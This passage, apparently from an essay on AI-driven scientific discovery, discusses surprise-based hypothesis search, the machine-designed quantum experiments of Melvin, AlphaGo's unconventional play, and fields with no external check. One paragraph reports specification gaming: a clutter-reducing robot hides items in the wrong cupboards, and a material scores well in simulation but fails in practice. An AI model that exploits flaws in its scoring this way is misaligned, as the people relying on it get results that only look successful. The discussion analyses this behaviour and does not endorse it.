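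surprise = *q* × log₂(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log₂((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the model's belief before the test and *q* is its belief afterwards. AutoDiscovery uses a fuller version that also takes into account how firmly the model holds each belief, but the simple version shows how the measure behaves:

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Belief after | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug for blood pressure also prevents migraine | 20% | 80% | 1.20 |
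| Exercise improves sleep | 60% | 80% | 0.13 |
| Vitamin pills prevent colds | 80% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Smoking harms the lungs | 99% | 99% | 0 |

A search that rewards surprise will not pursue the well-known link between smoking and lung damage. As the third row shows, it rewards finding that an expected effect is absent as much as finding an unexpected one. It therefore encourages reporting null results, which the language models in Bao and colleagues' survey hardly ever predicted.

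*AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports tests on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. With the same budget, the system made 5% to 29% more discoveries that surprised the language model than other search methods did. Experts in the relevant fields found about two-thirds of its discoveries surprising too.

The weakness of scoring results by surprise is that errors are also surprising. For example, a system that read the immigration survey's code for missing incomes as an actual income might conclude that people who don't answer questions are extremely rich, and give that finding a high score. Surprising results can also be unimportant, since a dataset may contain many unexpected but useless correlations. Someone still has to check the results and choose among them.

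When laboratories use the same AI system, the diversity of their discoveries depends mostly on their data. If 100 laboratories ran the system on the same public dataset, they would tend to find the same surprises, because they would all start from the same language model's prior beliefs. Laboratories with different data would find different surprises. Searching for surprise could therefore lead a community into unfamiliar areas if AI also helped it gather new kinds of data.

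### Designs that nobody had thought of

AI departs furthest from human habits when something other than human opinion decides whether an idea works. In *Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments* (2016), Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna describe a program called Melvin. They wanted to produce particular states of entangled light, in which measurements of separate photons are linked in ways that classical physics can't explain, but they often didn't know how to arrange the equipment. Melvin assembled virtual crystals, mirrors and beam splitters more or less at random and calculated the resulting state of the light. It kept the arrangements that produced a useful state, simplified them, and reused them as parts in later designs.

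Melvin found the first practical design for a state linking three photons that can each take more than two values. Many of Melvin's arrangements were asymmetrical and used techniques the physicists found hard to follow. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising cases, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that scientists first dismissed some machine-designed experiments as impossible and later confirmed that they worked.

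The best-known example of this freedom comes from the board game Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake, because players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. AlphaGo won the game. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. According to its lead researcher, David Silver, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own.

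Dharna and colleagues attribute this to what the system is rewarded for. AlphaGo Zero was rewarded for winning, whether or not anyone had ever played that way. A language model that learns to predict text does better the more closely it matches what people usually write, and an AI judge trained on experts' ratings reproduces their preferences. The results of a physics simulator don't depend on such preferences. The same is true of a proof checker in mathematics, which accepts any valid proof, however unusual. With tests like these, AI can try millions of strange ideas and keep the few that work, without anyone first having to judge them sensible.

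A system free to search hard for a high score will also find flaws in the scoring. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides everything in the wrong cupboards. In science, the equivalent might be a material with a high calculated power factor that falls apart when heated. King argues that a physical experiment is a better check because "nature is honest", meaning that the world is not trying to deceive anyone. But experiments can be noisy and badly designed, and they are far slower than simulations, so a laboratory can't test millions of strange ideas as a simulation can.

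Novelty of this kind doesn't automatically make a community more diverse, because everyone who runs the same search towards the same target may arrive at the same design. Silver says that professional Go players now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, which have become the new standard. But players have not simply imitated AI. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, and found that players made previously unseen moves more often after AI overtook them. Seeing that the old rules were wrong may have encouraged them to experiment. But the study compared moves with earlier play, and players can all depart from earlier play while becoming more alike.

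### Questions without an external check

The physicists who used Melvin chose which quantum states to look for, and no simulator could have shown whether those states were worth having. King makes the same point about AI that predicts things such as protein structures. People give it the problem, the data and the measure of success, and it doesn't necessarily work out which question to ask. He thinks scientists are still better than AI at recognising questions that are important and not merely easy to tackle. An external check can free AI from human habits when it solves a problem, but the choice of problem still depends on those habits.

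In some fields there is no good way to check even the solutions. No simulator could have shown which of the 73 teams was right about immigration and support for social policy. An AI system working on that question has to rely on human judgement, or on a model trained to imitate it. The value of a new theory or a long research programme may also take decades to become clear, which is too slow for a system that learns from its results.

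The strongest systems may therefore attract scientists to questions that a machine can check. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues already reported a shift towards safer questions. A physicist with a simulator could explore designs that no one has imagined, while colleagues abandon subjects without simulators. For those subjects, tools like DivAlign and HALO are more useful than a better search, because they draw on the differences between researchers and don't require answers that a machine can check.
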